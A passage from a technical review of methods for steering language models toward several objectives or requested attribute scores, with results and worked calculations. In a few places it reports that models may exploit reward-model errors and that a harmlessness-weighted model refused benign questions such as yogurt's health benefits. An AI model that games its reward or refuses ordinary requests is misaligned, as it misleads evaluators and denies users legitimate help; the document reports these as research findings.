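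Finding the exact multipliers would take a search at every token, so *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* uses a formula based on a quadratic approximation around zero. The paper's upper bound on the resulting error grows with the multipliers and the thresholds, which suggests the method is least reliable for demanding requests. SITAlign improved helpfulness with a threshold on harmlessness, and with a threshold on humour it improved the rate of wins and ties on helpfulness by about 10% over MOD.

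CAGE keeps the user's weights but changes how strongly each objective affects a token's probability. In Chen and colleagues' game, each objective has a player that can offer an incentive for a token, between zero and the objective's weighted reward for that token. The player's payoff rises when the model favours tokens with a high reward on its objective, but falls as the incentive grows, so offering the full reward is rarely the best choice. The program adjusts the incentives for 50 candidate tokens until they stop changing, then adds up the incentives for each token and reweights the probabilities. A penalty on pushing any candidate's probability close to zero helps preserve variety.

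On helpfulness and harmlessness, CAGE had a hypervolume of 261.26, against MOD's 114.05. A version of CAGE with a single reward model built like PARM's reached 176.60, well above PARM's 102.64, so the game itself probably contributes to the gain. With humour as a third objective, CAGE had only a small advantage over GenARM, 7.26 against 7.17. A method can also increase its hypervolume simply by diverging further from the unsteered model, so a fair comparison would hold that divergence equal.

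### Moving a hidden state toward a requested score

In their tests, all six methods treat higher scores as better. A method could target a goal vector G by using the negative distance from it, −d(r, G), as the reward. The best policy would then multiply each response's probability by exp(−d(r, G)/η). But a value model trained on this reward would work for only one goal. Pre-Control, the method by Zhang and colleagues, takes the requested scores as input and edits hidden states to reach them.

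The researchers first train a value function, a small neural network that reads the hidden state in the response model's last layer and predicts the final scores on five attributes. They generate one response to each training prompt and score it with a reward model called ArmoRM. Scoring many continuations of every partial response would be expensive, so the network also learns from its own later predictions. Its training target after a given token is

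(1 − λ) × (V₁ + λV₂ + … + λ^(m−1)Vₘ) + λ^m × final score

where Vₙ is its prediction n tokens later, m is the number of later predictions, and λ, unrelated to the multipliers in SITAlign, is 0.9. With two later predictions, the target is 0.1V₁ + 0.09V₂ + 0.81 × final score. With 50, the final score counts for only 0.5%, so its influence reaches the early tokens through the predictions in between. This technique is called temporal-difference learning. Carleton and colleagues deliberately avoided it for MAVIS because it can introduce bias and instability.

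During generation, the program calculates how a small change in the hidden state h would alter the predictions, and repeatedly applies

h ← h − α × gradient of [w₁(V₁(h) − G₁)² + … + w₅(V₅(h) − G₅)²]

Here Vᵢ(h) is the prediction for attribute i, Gᵢ is the requested score, and α is the step size. The steps move the prediction toward the requested score. If the requested verbosity is 3, they raise a prediction of 1 and lower a prediction of 4. In a simplified case where the prediction changes by one level per unit of movement, each step with α = 0.1 removes 20% of the gap, so a prediction of 1 rises to 1.4, then 1.72, then 1.98. The program stops when the prediction is close enough to the request, then draws the next token.

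If the attributes conflict, the squared gaps produce the same kind of compromise as L2 distance. The last layer feeds directly into the token probabilities, so the edit affects the rest of the response mainly through the tokens it makes more likely.

### Results on five attributes

Zhang and colleagues tested Pre-Control on general prompts from HelpSteer2 and on programming tasks. The table gives their results for Llama-3.2-3B. The general targets list scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The coding targets list scores for complexity and efficiency, style, explanation, instruction following and readability. Success rates cover only the prompts whose ordinary response missed the target.

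| Target | L1 without steering | Prompting: success | Prompting: L1 | Pre-Control: success | Pre-Control: L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (4, 4, 4, 2, 2) | 2.19 | 5.39% | 2.17 | 7.96% | 2.16 |
| General (4, 4, 4, 3, 3) | 3.12 | 1.20% | 3.12 | 1.81% | 3.02 |
| General (3, 3, 3, 2, 2) | 2.76 | 2.47% | 2.73 | 6.60% | 2.63 |
| Coding (3, 3, 3, 3, 3) | 2.29 | 6.80% | 2.21 | 17.46% | 2.08 |
| Coding (2, 3, 3, 2, 3) | 2.24 | 1.85% | 2.23 | 2.77% | 2.17 |
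| Coding (2, 2, 2, 2, 2) | 2.95 | 6.06% | 2.85 | 30.68% | 1.95 |

Results for the first target show why success rate and distance should be reported together. Pre-Control had a success rate of 7.96%, nearly 1.5 times the rate for prompting, but the average distance barely differed. The percentages correspond to 34 and 23 matches among 427 prompts, a gap that sampling error alone could produce. If both measures use whole-number scores, a response that missed the target had an L1 distance of at least 1, so correcting 34 of 427 should have lowered the average by at least 0.08. It fell by only 0.03, so the remaining responses moved slightly further from the target on average.

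The evidence is stronger across all the tests, where Pre-Control had the highest success rate of any method on every target, both for this model and for Phi-4-mini. The differences on some coding targets are too large to be chance. However, ArmoRM both supplied the training scores and judged the results, so some of the measured success may come from exploiting ArmoRM's errors.

In one example, a user asks what a phrase about "redundant" backup power in a data centre means. The ordinary response explains each part of the phrase and scores (4, 4, 4, 3, 3). With a target of (3, 3, 3, 2, 2), the steered response matches the target exactly, but it is only two sentences long and does not explain what "redundant" means.

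Repeating the process helped. The researchers added the previous response to the prompt, asked the model to answer again and steered the new answer. After three rounds on the first target, the total number of matches approached 80. Prompting improved in the second round and then levelled off. Generating 434 responses took 0.09 GPU hours with Pre-Control, about 4.5 times the 0.02 GPU hours needed without steering.

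Zhang and colleagues also used requested scores to explore the Pareto front between coherence and complexity. They generated ordinary responses, kept those that no other response dominated, and placed new targets between neighbouring points. They then steered toward whichever target was furthest from any point on the front, and repeated this until the budget ran out.

| Method | Hypervolume | Points on the front | GPU hours |
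|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 7.03 | 29 | Not applicable |
| Grid sampling | 7.54 | 45 | 3.3 |
| Pre-Control | 12.66 | 69 | 0.4 |

Scores for both coherence and complexity rose after steering. This is useful for finding better trade-offs, but it doesn't measure how often a response reached the target it was steered toward.

### Why an expected score is not enough

Pre-Control's value function predicts an expected score, which is an average over the ways a response might continue. If a response is equally likely to end with a verbosity of 0 or 4, its expected score is 2. When the requested score is also 2, the program makes no correction, even though the response will never score 2.

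Zhang and colleagues state their aim as minimising E[(R − τ)²], where R is the final score and τ the requested one. To see what the value function misses, write R − τ as (R − E[R]) + (E[R] − τ), square it and take the average. The cross term averages to zero, which leaves

E[(R − τ)²] = (E[R] − τ)² + Var(R)

The gradient steps reduce only the first term. The table compares three possible situations for a request of 2.

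| Possible final scores | (E[R] − τ)² | Var(R) | E[(R − τ)²] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 4, equally likely | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Always 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first situation is as good as the last and better than always scoring 3 when judged by the expected score, but it is the worst of the three when judged by the expected squared error.

The problem is less severe in practice because the value function makes a new prediction for every token. Once a response is clearly heading for a 0, the expected score drops and the steps push it back up. But the correction may come too late, because a response that already has three paragraphs of extra detail can't become concise in its last sentence.

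A second output that predicts E[R²] would fix this for a single objective, because

E[(R − τ)²] = E[R²] − 2τE[R] + τ²

Those two predictions are enough to calculate the expected squared error for any requested score. Another option is to predict a probability for each level and steer toward the requested one. Matching several objectives exactly is harder, because separate predictions don't show whether the matches will occur in the same continuation. If half of the possible continuations have the right verbosity and half have the right coherence, the share with both could be anything from none to half. MAVIS and RMOD would have the same weakness if someone adapted them to a goal vector by comparing expected scores with the request.

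### Fixed vectors and the attribute that dominates

A steering vector is a simpler way to change hidden states. Developers collect pairs of responses with and without a quality, such as conciseness, and average the difference between their hidden states. During generation, they add the resulting vector v to each hidden state:

h′ = h + α₁v₁ + … + αₙvₙ

The strengths α determine how strongly each vector steers the model. The method needs no value function or gradient steps, but the vectors can interfere with one another. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured this interference in Llama-3.2-3B. In one layer, the longest vector in a set of personality traits was 2.8 times as long as the shortest. In a set of conversational tones, the cosine between "concise" and "expert" was −0.45. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and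 −1 means they are opposite.

To see the effect, take two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of −0.45. Adding both gives each attribute a push of only 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 in its own direction. If the first vector is 2.8 times as long, the push along the second becomes

1 − 0.45 × 2.8 = −0.26

so the weaker attribute moves backwards even though the user asked for more of it. Making all vectors the same length prevents this reversal but not the partial cancellation.

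Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, give an example in words. Asked how immigration has harmed the job market, a model steered equally toward helpfulness and lack of bias accepted the premise and listed harms. Helpfulness had dominated. Their method, MAT-Steer, multiplies each vector by a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the current hidden state:

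h′ = h + G₁(h)v₁ + … + Gₙ(h)vₙ

For instance, the bias gate should open on the word "harmed" and stay nearly closed on "the". Training moves the hidden states of poor responses toward those of good ones. It also penalises vectors that are not at right angles to each other and gates that open on states that are already good. Finally, the program restores the hidden state's original length.

In 55.82% of comparisons on HelpSteer prompts, GPT-4 gave MAT-Steer's response a higher average score across the five attributes than the response from LITO, the best competing steering method. But correctness and helpfulness would still rise together in most responses, because putting vectors at right angles does not make the qualities themselves independent. MAT-Steer also treats every score of 3 or 4 as good, so users can't ask it for a complexity of 1. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, it matched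 (4, 4, 4, 2, 2) 5.17% of the time, slightly less often than prompting did. On (3, 3, 3, 2, 2), its average distance from the target was smaller than Pre-Control's, 2.57 against 2.63, but it had fewer exact matches.

ORBIT, by Ghasemi and colleagues, rotates the part of the hidden state that relates to any of the chosen attributes, instead of adding a separate vector for each. The rotation preserves that part's length and leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged. Attributes on which the state points the wrong way determine the new direction, in proportion to how far off they are. For example, if the state's components along two perpendicular attribute directions are −3 and −1, the rotation turns them into 3 and 1. The method needs no training when the attributes change. An optional extra push helps when the relevant part of the state is small.

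In a test with pairs of personality traits on Llama-3.2-3B, the average trait score rose from 1.76 to 4.03 out of 10 with ORBIT and to 2.50 with added vectors. To detect domination, Ghasemi and colleagues also calculated a geometric gain, the geometric mean of the changes in the attributes, which is positive only if all of them improved. The gain was 2.32 for ORBIT and 0.49 for added vectors. With three tones instead of pairs of traits, it fell to 0.02 for ORBIT and −0.13 for added vectors. Averages hide some failures here too, since only 57% of the requested traits improved in a typical response in the test with pairs.

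### Choosing the steering strength

When the aim is a requested score, success first rises and then falls as the steering gets stronger. Suppose the unsteered responses have an average verbosity of 1 and each unit of strength adds one level. Individual responses vary around the average with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the scorer rounds to the nearest level. The chance of scoring exactly 3 is then:

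| Strength | Average verbosity | Chance of scoring 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2 | 16% |
| 2 | 3 | 68% |
| 3 | 4 | 16% |

Steering too strongly also damages the text. Ghasemi and colleagues therefore set the strength of added vectors to the largest value that kept the responses coherent. Even so, on single personality traits in Qwen-2.5-7B, coherence fell from 93.8 to 83.7 out of 100 with added vectors, compared with 88.8 for ORBIT. They suggest this is because added vectors accumulate from layer to layer, whereas a rotation preserves the hidden state's length.

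The largest strength that keeps responses coherent suits a user who wants as much of a quality as possible. A user who wants a particular level has to calibrate the strength by scoring responses at several settings and choosing the one that comes closest. Because the vectors interact, their strengths have to be tested together, and five settings for each of three attributes make 125 combinations. ORBIT's rotation has no strength setting, and its extra push raises or suppresses an attribute without aiming at a level.

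Pre-Control is less sensitive to step size because it stops when the predicted score reaches the requested one. The step size mainly determines how quickly it gets there. In a test with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1, the success rate stayed between 6.51% and 6.99%. A much larger step could still overshoot. In the simplified case above, a step size over 0.5 moves the prediction past the target, and one over 1 widens the gap with each step.

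The best strength also differs between prompts. A response that would have scored 2 for verbosity needs a smaller push to reach 3 than one that would have scored 0. A fixed vector pushes both equally, so a strength calibrated on the average prompt will overshoot on the first and fall short on the second.

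## Training one model to take the goal as input

The methods described so far do extra work for every request, without changing the response model's parameters. The alternative is to train the model once to respond to a goal in its prompt. Each request then takes one extra line of text and one response.

The line that states the goal can contain target scores, such as "complexity 1, verbosity 3", or weights, such as "80% harmless, 20% helpful". Only target scores can specify a level for each attribute, because weights give just their relative importance.

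### The earlier approach: merging models

Before researchers trained a single model for all requests, they trained one copy per objective and merged the copies. In *Rewarded soups* (2023), the user's weights determine an average of the copies' parameters:

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + … + wₙθₙ

Merging models takes one training run per objective instead of one per combination of weights. The copies must share an architecture and a starting point, and the merged models are not trained further. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* that building a merged model for each query takes a lot of computation when there are many objectives and possible weights.

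### Target scores in the prompt: SteerLM

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, trained a model to accept target scores in four steps:

1. They trained a scorer on human ratings of seven attributes, including quality, humour and toxicity, each converted to a whole number from 0 to 9.
2. The scorer labelled the responses in other datasets, including about 349,000 conversations that had no such ratings.
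3. They trained a language model to produce each response from its prompt and its scores. The loss is −log P(response | prompt, scores).
4. The trained model generated new responses to requests for a quality of 9. The scorer rated them, and the model trained again on the responses with the scores they had actually received.

The last step uses the relabelling trick from robotics. At inference time, the user writes the wanted scores where the labels used to be.

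The main benchmark had 80 prompts, and GPT-4 judged the responses. A version with 43 billion parameters scored 104.2% of ChatGPT 3.5's total. Every prompt had the same targets, 9 for quality and helpfulness and 0 for everything else, so the result is evidence that the responses were good, but the benchmark didn't test whether the model could meet intermediate targets.

Wang and colleagues applied the recipe to Llama 2 70B, with attributes scored from 0 to 4 as in the running example. In their later work on HelpSteer2, they noted that the original method does not explicitly make responses follow the requested scores. The loss in step 3 rewards the model for reproducing training text and does not depend on the scores of the model's own responses.

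Their revision, SteerLM 2.0, trains toward the distribution that a scorer implies. By Bayes' rule,

P(response | scores, prompt) ∝ P(scores | response, prompt) × P(response | prompt)

Suppose a model can give only two responses, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the scorer gives them a 5% and a 60% chance of having the requested scores. Multiplying each probability by the matching chance gives 0.045 and 0.06, so the model should give the second response 0.06/0.105, or 57%, of the time. SteerLM 2.0 samples several responses to each prompt and uses a KL divergence loss to move the model toward these target probabilities.

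*Steerable by Design* (2026) fine-tuned a model on 361,018 conversations with a SteerLM-style list of attributes and levels, as a baseline for a newer method.

### Why rare combinations are hard to learn

A model trained this way learns to produce a combination of scores from training responses that have that combination, and some combinations are rare. If 1% of responses have a complexity of 4, 1% have a verbosity of 0 and the two are independent, only about two of the 21,362 responses in HelpSteer2 have both. If complex responses tend to be long, there may be none. The model then has to combine what it learned about each score separately.

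Labelling errors make this worse. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a certain combination of scores, and the scorer wrongly assigns that combination to another two in 1,000. Two thirds of the training examples labelled with that combination then don't have it.

In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) found this kind of shortage in a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. Most responses had middling rewards, and few came close to the best available trade-offs. Their method, RiC, starts by labeling data and training the model much as SteerLM does, but it rescales the scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and writes them to one decimal place.

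RiC then generates the missing examples. It requests the maximum score on every objective except one, which gets a random target, and scores the responses. A filter discards any response in the bottom 70% on every objective. The model trains on the remaining responses and on original examples that pass the same filter.

This filter suits users who want high scores, but it removes the most useful examples for a goal vector in the middle of the scale, because every response it keeps is in the top 30% on at least one objective. Someone who wants to serve all goals equally could instead request score combinations from across the whole scale and keep the rarest results.

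Users of RiC normally supply weights, which a formula converts into targets. With two objectives, a weight of at least 0.5 sets the target to the maximum, and a smaller weight w sets it to

minimum + 2w × (maximum − minimum)

If scores run from −2 to 2, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 become targets of 2 and 0.4. A user with a goal vector could skip the formula and write the targets directly. Yang and colleagues show that, with a single reward, outputs score higher when a higher score is requested, but their tests with several rewards all compute the targets from weights.

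RiC took much less compute to train than the alternatives. On Llama-2 7B with two objectives, it took 54.0 GPU hours for the first stage and 153.2 with two rounds of generated examples. Merging took 622.7 hours, and training a separate model for each of five sets of weights took 1,477.1.

However, the results depend heavily on the scorers. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, scored RiC's responses with reward models not used in training, and RiC's Pareto front fell well behind those of methods based on reinforcement learning. They conclude that RiC fits the reward models it was trained with more than the qualities those models are supposed to measure.

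Training on low-scoring responses also lets anyone who can edit the line with the targets ask for a harmful response. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this as a risk of all such methods. A provider can reduce the risk by writing the line itself and restricting the values users may choose.

### MOC: a target in form, weights in practice

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, use reinforcement learning instead of labelled examples. Their method, Multi-Objective Control (MOC), puts a preference vector p in the prompt, scores the model's response and maximises

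c₁ × (weighted sum of the objectives) − c₂ × max(0, MSE(average rewards, p) − 0.1)

The weights in the first term are the entries of p. MSE is the mean squared difference between the reward vector and p, and only the amount above 0.1 counts. The program recalculates c₁ and c₂ during training to find a direction that improves both terms.

The second term treats p as a target, much as Pre-Control treats requested scores. But the entries of p must be non-negative and add up to 1, and He and colleagues define them as the importance of each objective. Requests for scores of (1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2) and (4, 4, 4) would all become (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), so p cannot represent the score level the user wants.

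The scale of the rewards also prevents p from working as a target. MOC normalises each reward as

(reward − running average) / (2 × standard deviation) + 1

Normalisation maps a reward equal to the running average to 1, so an entry of 0.5 in p corresponds to a reward one standard deviation below average. With two objectives, the entries of p average 0.5 over the training set. If the running average tracks the model's current rewards, the normalised rewards average about 1. The mean squared difference between the normalised rewards and p, averaged over all preference vectors, is then at least 0.5² = 0.25, so the model cannot get it below 0.1 for every preference vector.

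An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B fits this reading. He and colleagues removed one term at a time and measured Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that counts the pairs of requests whose results come out in the right order:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

| Training objective | Kendall's tau | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 0.96 | 10.905 |
| Weighted sum only | 0.56 | 6.334 |
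| Squared difference only | 0.02 | 1.869 |

The squared difference clearly helps when combined with the weighted sum, but it gives the user no control when used alone. In practice, p acts as a set of relative weights.

In the main tests on Llama-2 7B, MOC had a tau of 1.00 both for humour against helpfulness and for harmlessness against helpfulness. RiC had 0.78 and 0.91, and merged models had 1.00 and 0.96, so MOC's lead over merging was small. With three objectives, MOC's tau was 0.83 for harmlessness, 0.51 for helpfulness and 0.65 for humour. Its average was 0.66, compared with 0.33 for RiC. Without ties, a tau of 0.51 would mean that about one pair in four was in the wrong order.

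These figures use average rewards for each preference vector, and individual responses can be odd. When asked how to get close to a crocodile without being bitten, with humour and helpfulness weighted equally, the model recommended enchantments and leather armour.

### MO-ODPO: learning weights from pairs

Gupta and colleagues make no attempt to set a target. Their method, MO-ODPO, builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses without a separate reinforcement learning algorithm. For each training prompt, the program draws random weights, writes them into the prompt and generates two responses. Reward models score both, and the response with the higher weighted sum becomes the preferred one. The loss is

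−log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

where y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ the other one, π the model in training, π₀ the starting model and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Lowering the loss makes y⁺ more likely relative to y⁻, and β controls the pull toward the starting model.

Changing the weights can reverse which response in a training pair is preferred. Suppose two responses score (0.9, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6) on helpfulness and harmlessness. With weights of (0.8, 0.2), their weighted sums are 0.76 and 0.44, so the first is preferred. With weights of (0.2, 0.8), the sums are 0.34 and 0.56, so the second is preferred. If one response is better on both objectives, it is preferred under any weights, so training on that pair improves quality but doesn't teach the model to use the weights.

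On two tasks with the small model PaLM 2 XS, MO-ODPO achieved a better Pareto front than RiC, merged models trained with reinforcement learning, and a variant of MO-ODPO that used reinforcement learning. Its responses also had win rates 3 to 15% higher than the baselines' when a language model judged them. But Gupta and colleagues write that weights can "guide the outcomes but not guarantee them".

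### How the choice of training weights leaves gaps

MO-ODPO draws its weights from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α determines where they tend to fall. The table shows the calculated shares for two objectives.

| α | One objective weighted above 90% | Both weighted between 40% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 47% |

With α = 5, only about one training prompt in 560 has a weight above 90% on a single objective, so the training data includes almost no examples of users who care mainly about one objective.

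No single value of α works best for every task. On the helpful and harmless conversations, Gupta and colleagues found that a low α produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. On summaries, a high α made all responses cluster around one trade-off. The best values were 1.0 for the conversations and 0.7 for the summaries. Lee and colleagues found that α = 5 was the best of three fixed settings for harmlessness against helpfulness but the worst for humour against helpfulness.

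Part of the problem is that training maximises the average reward. Suppose 10% of the sampled weights are hard to do well on. Model A gets a weighted reward of 3 on the easy weights and 0 on the hard ones, while model B gets 2 and 1. The averages are 2.7 and 1.9, so training favours A even though it fails one user in ten.

### MAESTRO: moving training toward the worst-served weights

Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, changes the distribution of weights while the model trains:

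maximise over models, the minimum over α of E[w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ]

where the weights come from a Dirichlet distribution with a separate α for each objective. The part of the program that chooses α is called the adversary. Each round works as follows:

1. The program draws weights for eight prompts from the current distribution, which starts out uniform. The model responds, and the reward models score the responses.
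2. The program converts each reward into an approximate rank within the batch, so that an objective with larger numbers doesn't dominate, and calculates the weighted sum of the ranks.
3. The adversary adjusts α so that weights with low sums become more likely.
4. The program draws weights for 64 more prompts from the new distribution, and the model trains on their weighted rewards with PPO.

The weights appear in the prompt as a sentence, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", along with a description of each objective. In one example, the user asks which animals to hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists animals. With equal weights, it adds advice on laws and licences, and with all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses.

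The table shows the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts that are often harmful. All methods used Llama-2 7B. The last column gives each method's weighted reward at the reward weights where it performed worst, averaged over five runs. Panacea is a single-model method that builds the reward weights into extra parameters in each layer.

| Method | GPU hours of training | Reward at the worst-served weights |
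|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each of 11 sets of weights | 101.94 | Not reported |
| *Rewarded soups* | 18.53 | 0.293 |
| *Bone Soups*, a variant of merging | At least 18.78 | 0.407 |
| RiC | 20.12 | 0.024 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 0.315 |
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 0.760 |

MAESTRO had the best worst-case result and took less than half the training time of any other method. It trained in 8.95 hours on one A100 GPU, using existing reward models. Training times are comparable only within a study, since RiC took 153.2 hours in its original tests and 20.12 hours here.

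MAESTRO also did best at trading off humour against helpfulness, with a worst case of 1.084 compared with 0.665 for *Bone Soups*. It had no such advantage on summaries, where the two objectives barely conflict and so the adversary can do little. Lee and colleagues left MO-ODPO's numbers out of the comparison because they could not reproduce its spread of trade-offs on Llama-2 7B. They attribute this to their own set-up, which trained only a small set of added parameters.

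The adversary selects only for low rewards, so, like RMOD, it can waste effort where no improvement is possible. If one set of weights earns a reward of 1 out of a possible 1 and another earns 2 out of a possible 3, the adversary assigns more training to the first, which is already at its maximum.

MAESTRO still outperformed the other methods when Lee and colleagues scored its responses with reward models not used in training. The test also exposed a flaw in the original harmlessness reward model. On one dataset, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused questions such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original reward model had rewarded those refusals, but the new one penalised them.

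### Training compared with steering a frozen model

| | One model trained on goals or weights | Rewriting prompts and selecting responses | Steering during generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Permission to train the model | Text in and text out | Token probabilities or hidden states |
| Cost per response | One ordinary response | Several responses, or many rewrites | One slower response |
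| Adding an objective | Usually more training | A new scorer | Usually a new value model or vector |
| Form of request tested | Mostly weights | Goal vectors | Weights, thresholds and goal vectors |

Training needs less hardware than it once did. SteerLM used a cluster of 128 GPUs, while He et al. trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single desktop GPU. People who use a commercial model through an API still depend on the provider to do the training.

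Whether training saves GPU time depends on the number of requests. Pre-Control's steering added about 0.00016 GPU hours per response in its tests. At that rate, steering about 55,000 responses uses as much GPU time as 8.95 hours of training. Drawing 16 unsteered responses per request uses that much after about 13,000 requests. These figures are rough because the models differed in size and the calculation leaves out the GPU time for scoring and for training Pre-Control's value function.

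New objectives may not always require retraining. Lee and colleagues took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and, by changing only the prompt, asked it for trade-offs between humour and helpfulness. Its responses covered a range four to five times as wide as the untrained model's on the same prompts. However, only humour was new, since the model had already been trained on helpfulness.

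*Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also adapts the weights. A small network chooses weights for each training prompt and adjusts them based on the model's responses. The researchers argue that a response that misses a fixed target still represents a valid trade-off, and that training strictly toward the target wastes this information.

Precision is the least tested of the four. The main evaluations of RiC, MOC, MO-ODPO and MAESTRO average the rewards over many prompts for each set of weights and compare the resulting Pareto fronts, sometimes with hypervolume or rank correlation. An operator could use such a front to find the weights that give a certain average score, but none of these evaluations measures how often a single response receives exactly the requested scores.

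The missing test would put a goal vector in the prompt of a model trained on target scores and score each response with a separate scorer. It would then compare goal completion and max error with those of a model given the same goal vector but not trained on target scores. Even a modest gain would be useful, because sampling several responses and selecting the closest to the goal could increase it. If training raised the chance of an exact match on three objectives from 0.8% to 5% for every request, the chance of at least one match in 16 independent draws would rise from 12% to 56%.

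## Finding overshoot, side effects and interference between goals

The distance between a response and its goal shows how large the miss is but not what caused it, and different causes need different remedies. The steering may have been too weak or too strong, a quality that should have stayed the same may have changed, or a second goal may have made the first harder to reach.

### Splitting the error in two

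Chang and colleagues separate errors in the size of a change from errors in its direction. They studied text rewriting, so every trial has three score vectors: z₀ for the source text, z* for the request and ẑ for the rewritten text. The steering error is the L2 distance between z* and ẑ. If u is the direction of the requested change, written as a vector of length 1, the error splits into a part along u and a part at right angles to it:

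miscalibration = |(z* − ẑ) · u| / ‖z* − z₀‖

orthogonality = ‖(z* − ẑ) − [(z* − ẑ) · u] u‖ / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

Miscalibration is the error in the direction of the requested change, divided by the size of that change. Orthogonality is the error perpendicular to that direction, divided by the size of the actual change.

Suppose a text scores 0.3 for reading difficulty and 0.4 for formality, on scales from 0 to 1. The user wants a difficulty of 0.7 and the same formality, so z* = (0.7, 0.4). The rewritten text scores (0.6, 0.8).

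- The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.41.
- The requested change is 0.4 and the rewrite falls 0.1 short, so miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25.
- The actual change is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, of which 0.4 is sideways, so orthogonality is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

Most of this error is a side effect. Pushing harder would close the small gap in difficulty but would probably raise formality further.

Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested and the actual change, so 0.8 means the text moved about 53° off course. A text that moves in exactly the wrong direction also has an orthogonality of 0, but its miscalibration is above 1. A miscalibration of exactly 1 means no progress toward the request. Miscalibration is an absolute value, so it doesn't distinguish overshoot from undershoot, and a developer who wants to correct them should keep the sign.

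When there is no source text, the average scores of several unsteered responses can serve as z₀. Suppose that average is (2, 2, 4) for complexity, verbosity and coherence, the goal is (1, 3, 4) and the steered response scores (2, 4, 3). The requested change is (−1, +1, 0) and the actual change is (0, +2, −1). All three scores miss the goal by one level, but miscalibration is 0 because the overshoot on verbosity cancels the lack of movement on complexity. The whole error then counts as orthogonality, including the error on the two qualities the user wanted to change. For requests that cover several qualities, the signed gap between the score and the goal on each quality (here +1, +1 and −1) is easier to act on.

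### Side effects in text rewriting

Chang and colleagues measured four qualities with rules. Reading difficulty is the Flesch-Kincaid grade and length is the word count. Lexical diversity is roughly how many words a text runs on before it starts to repeat itself. Formality depends on parts of speech:

formality = (N − V + 100) / 2

where N is the percentage of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and V is the percentage of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections. Each of the 2,048 requests called for changes of 0.1 to 0.7 on three of these qualities and no change on the fourth.

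Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for a baseline that picks levels at random. Returning the source text unchanged would be a stricter baseline, with an error equal to the size of the requested change (0.69 if three qualities should each move by 0.4). Llama-3.3-70B also had the lowest median orthogonality of the models tested, but its value of 0.718 still means a change about 46° away from the requested direction. Greater model size mainly reduced miscalibration, the other part of the error. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.455 for Llama-3.1-70B, while orthogonality barely differed.

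Requests that went against a common association between goals were harder to meet. Llama-3.3-70B had a median error of 0.404 when prompted to move reading difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when prompted to move them in opposite directions, such as harder to read but less formal. GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had the same weakness. Llama-3.3-70B also tended to make texts more formal when prompted only to make them harder to read.

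A writer can lengthen sentences without changing the mix of nouns and verbs, so this link does not follow from the formulas alone. The source texts do not fully explain it either. Several qualities were correlated in those texts, but many of these correlations changed sign in Llama-3.1-8B's rewrites once Chang and colleagues accounted for the source and the instruction. They take this as preliminary evidence that the model itself links the qualities.

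The newest models in the study date from spring 2025, so these figures do not show how large the side effects are in current frontier models. The researchers published their code, so a developer can run the same test on a newer model.

### What prompts, selection and training changed

The prompts in the main tests included an instruction not to change anything else about the text. Removing that instruction and adding concrete editing suggestions cut Llama-3.1-8B's median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. The instruction may have also discouraged some of the requested changes. Orthogonality stayed high under every prompt.

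Selecting the best of several responses worked better. With the best of four, Llama-3.1-8B had an orthogonality of 0.673 and a median error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one response. Llama could therefore produce better rewrites, but each doubling of the number of responses, up to 128, lowered the median error by at most 0.031.

Chang and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning, using only reading difficulty and formality. Each request named one quality to change, and the other had to stay the same. The table gives averages over 1,024 requests on new texts.

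| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one response | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Untrained, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on the full steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on the full error more than halved that error, almost entirely by correcting the size of the change. Orthogonality rose slightly, but the untrained model's score was artificially low because it copied 135 of the 1,024 texts unchanged. Assuming those copies were scored as 0, its average on the texts it changed was 0.169, close to the trained model's 0.160, so side effects remained about as large as before.

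The last two rows show the risk of optimising only one part of the error. The model trained only to avoid sideways movement did avoid it, but its miscalibration of 1.463 is worse than that of a model that leaves every text unchanged.

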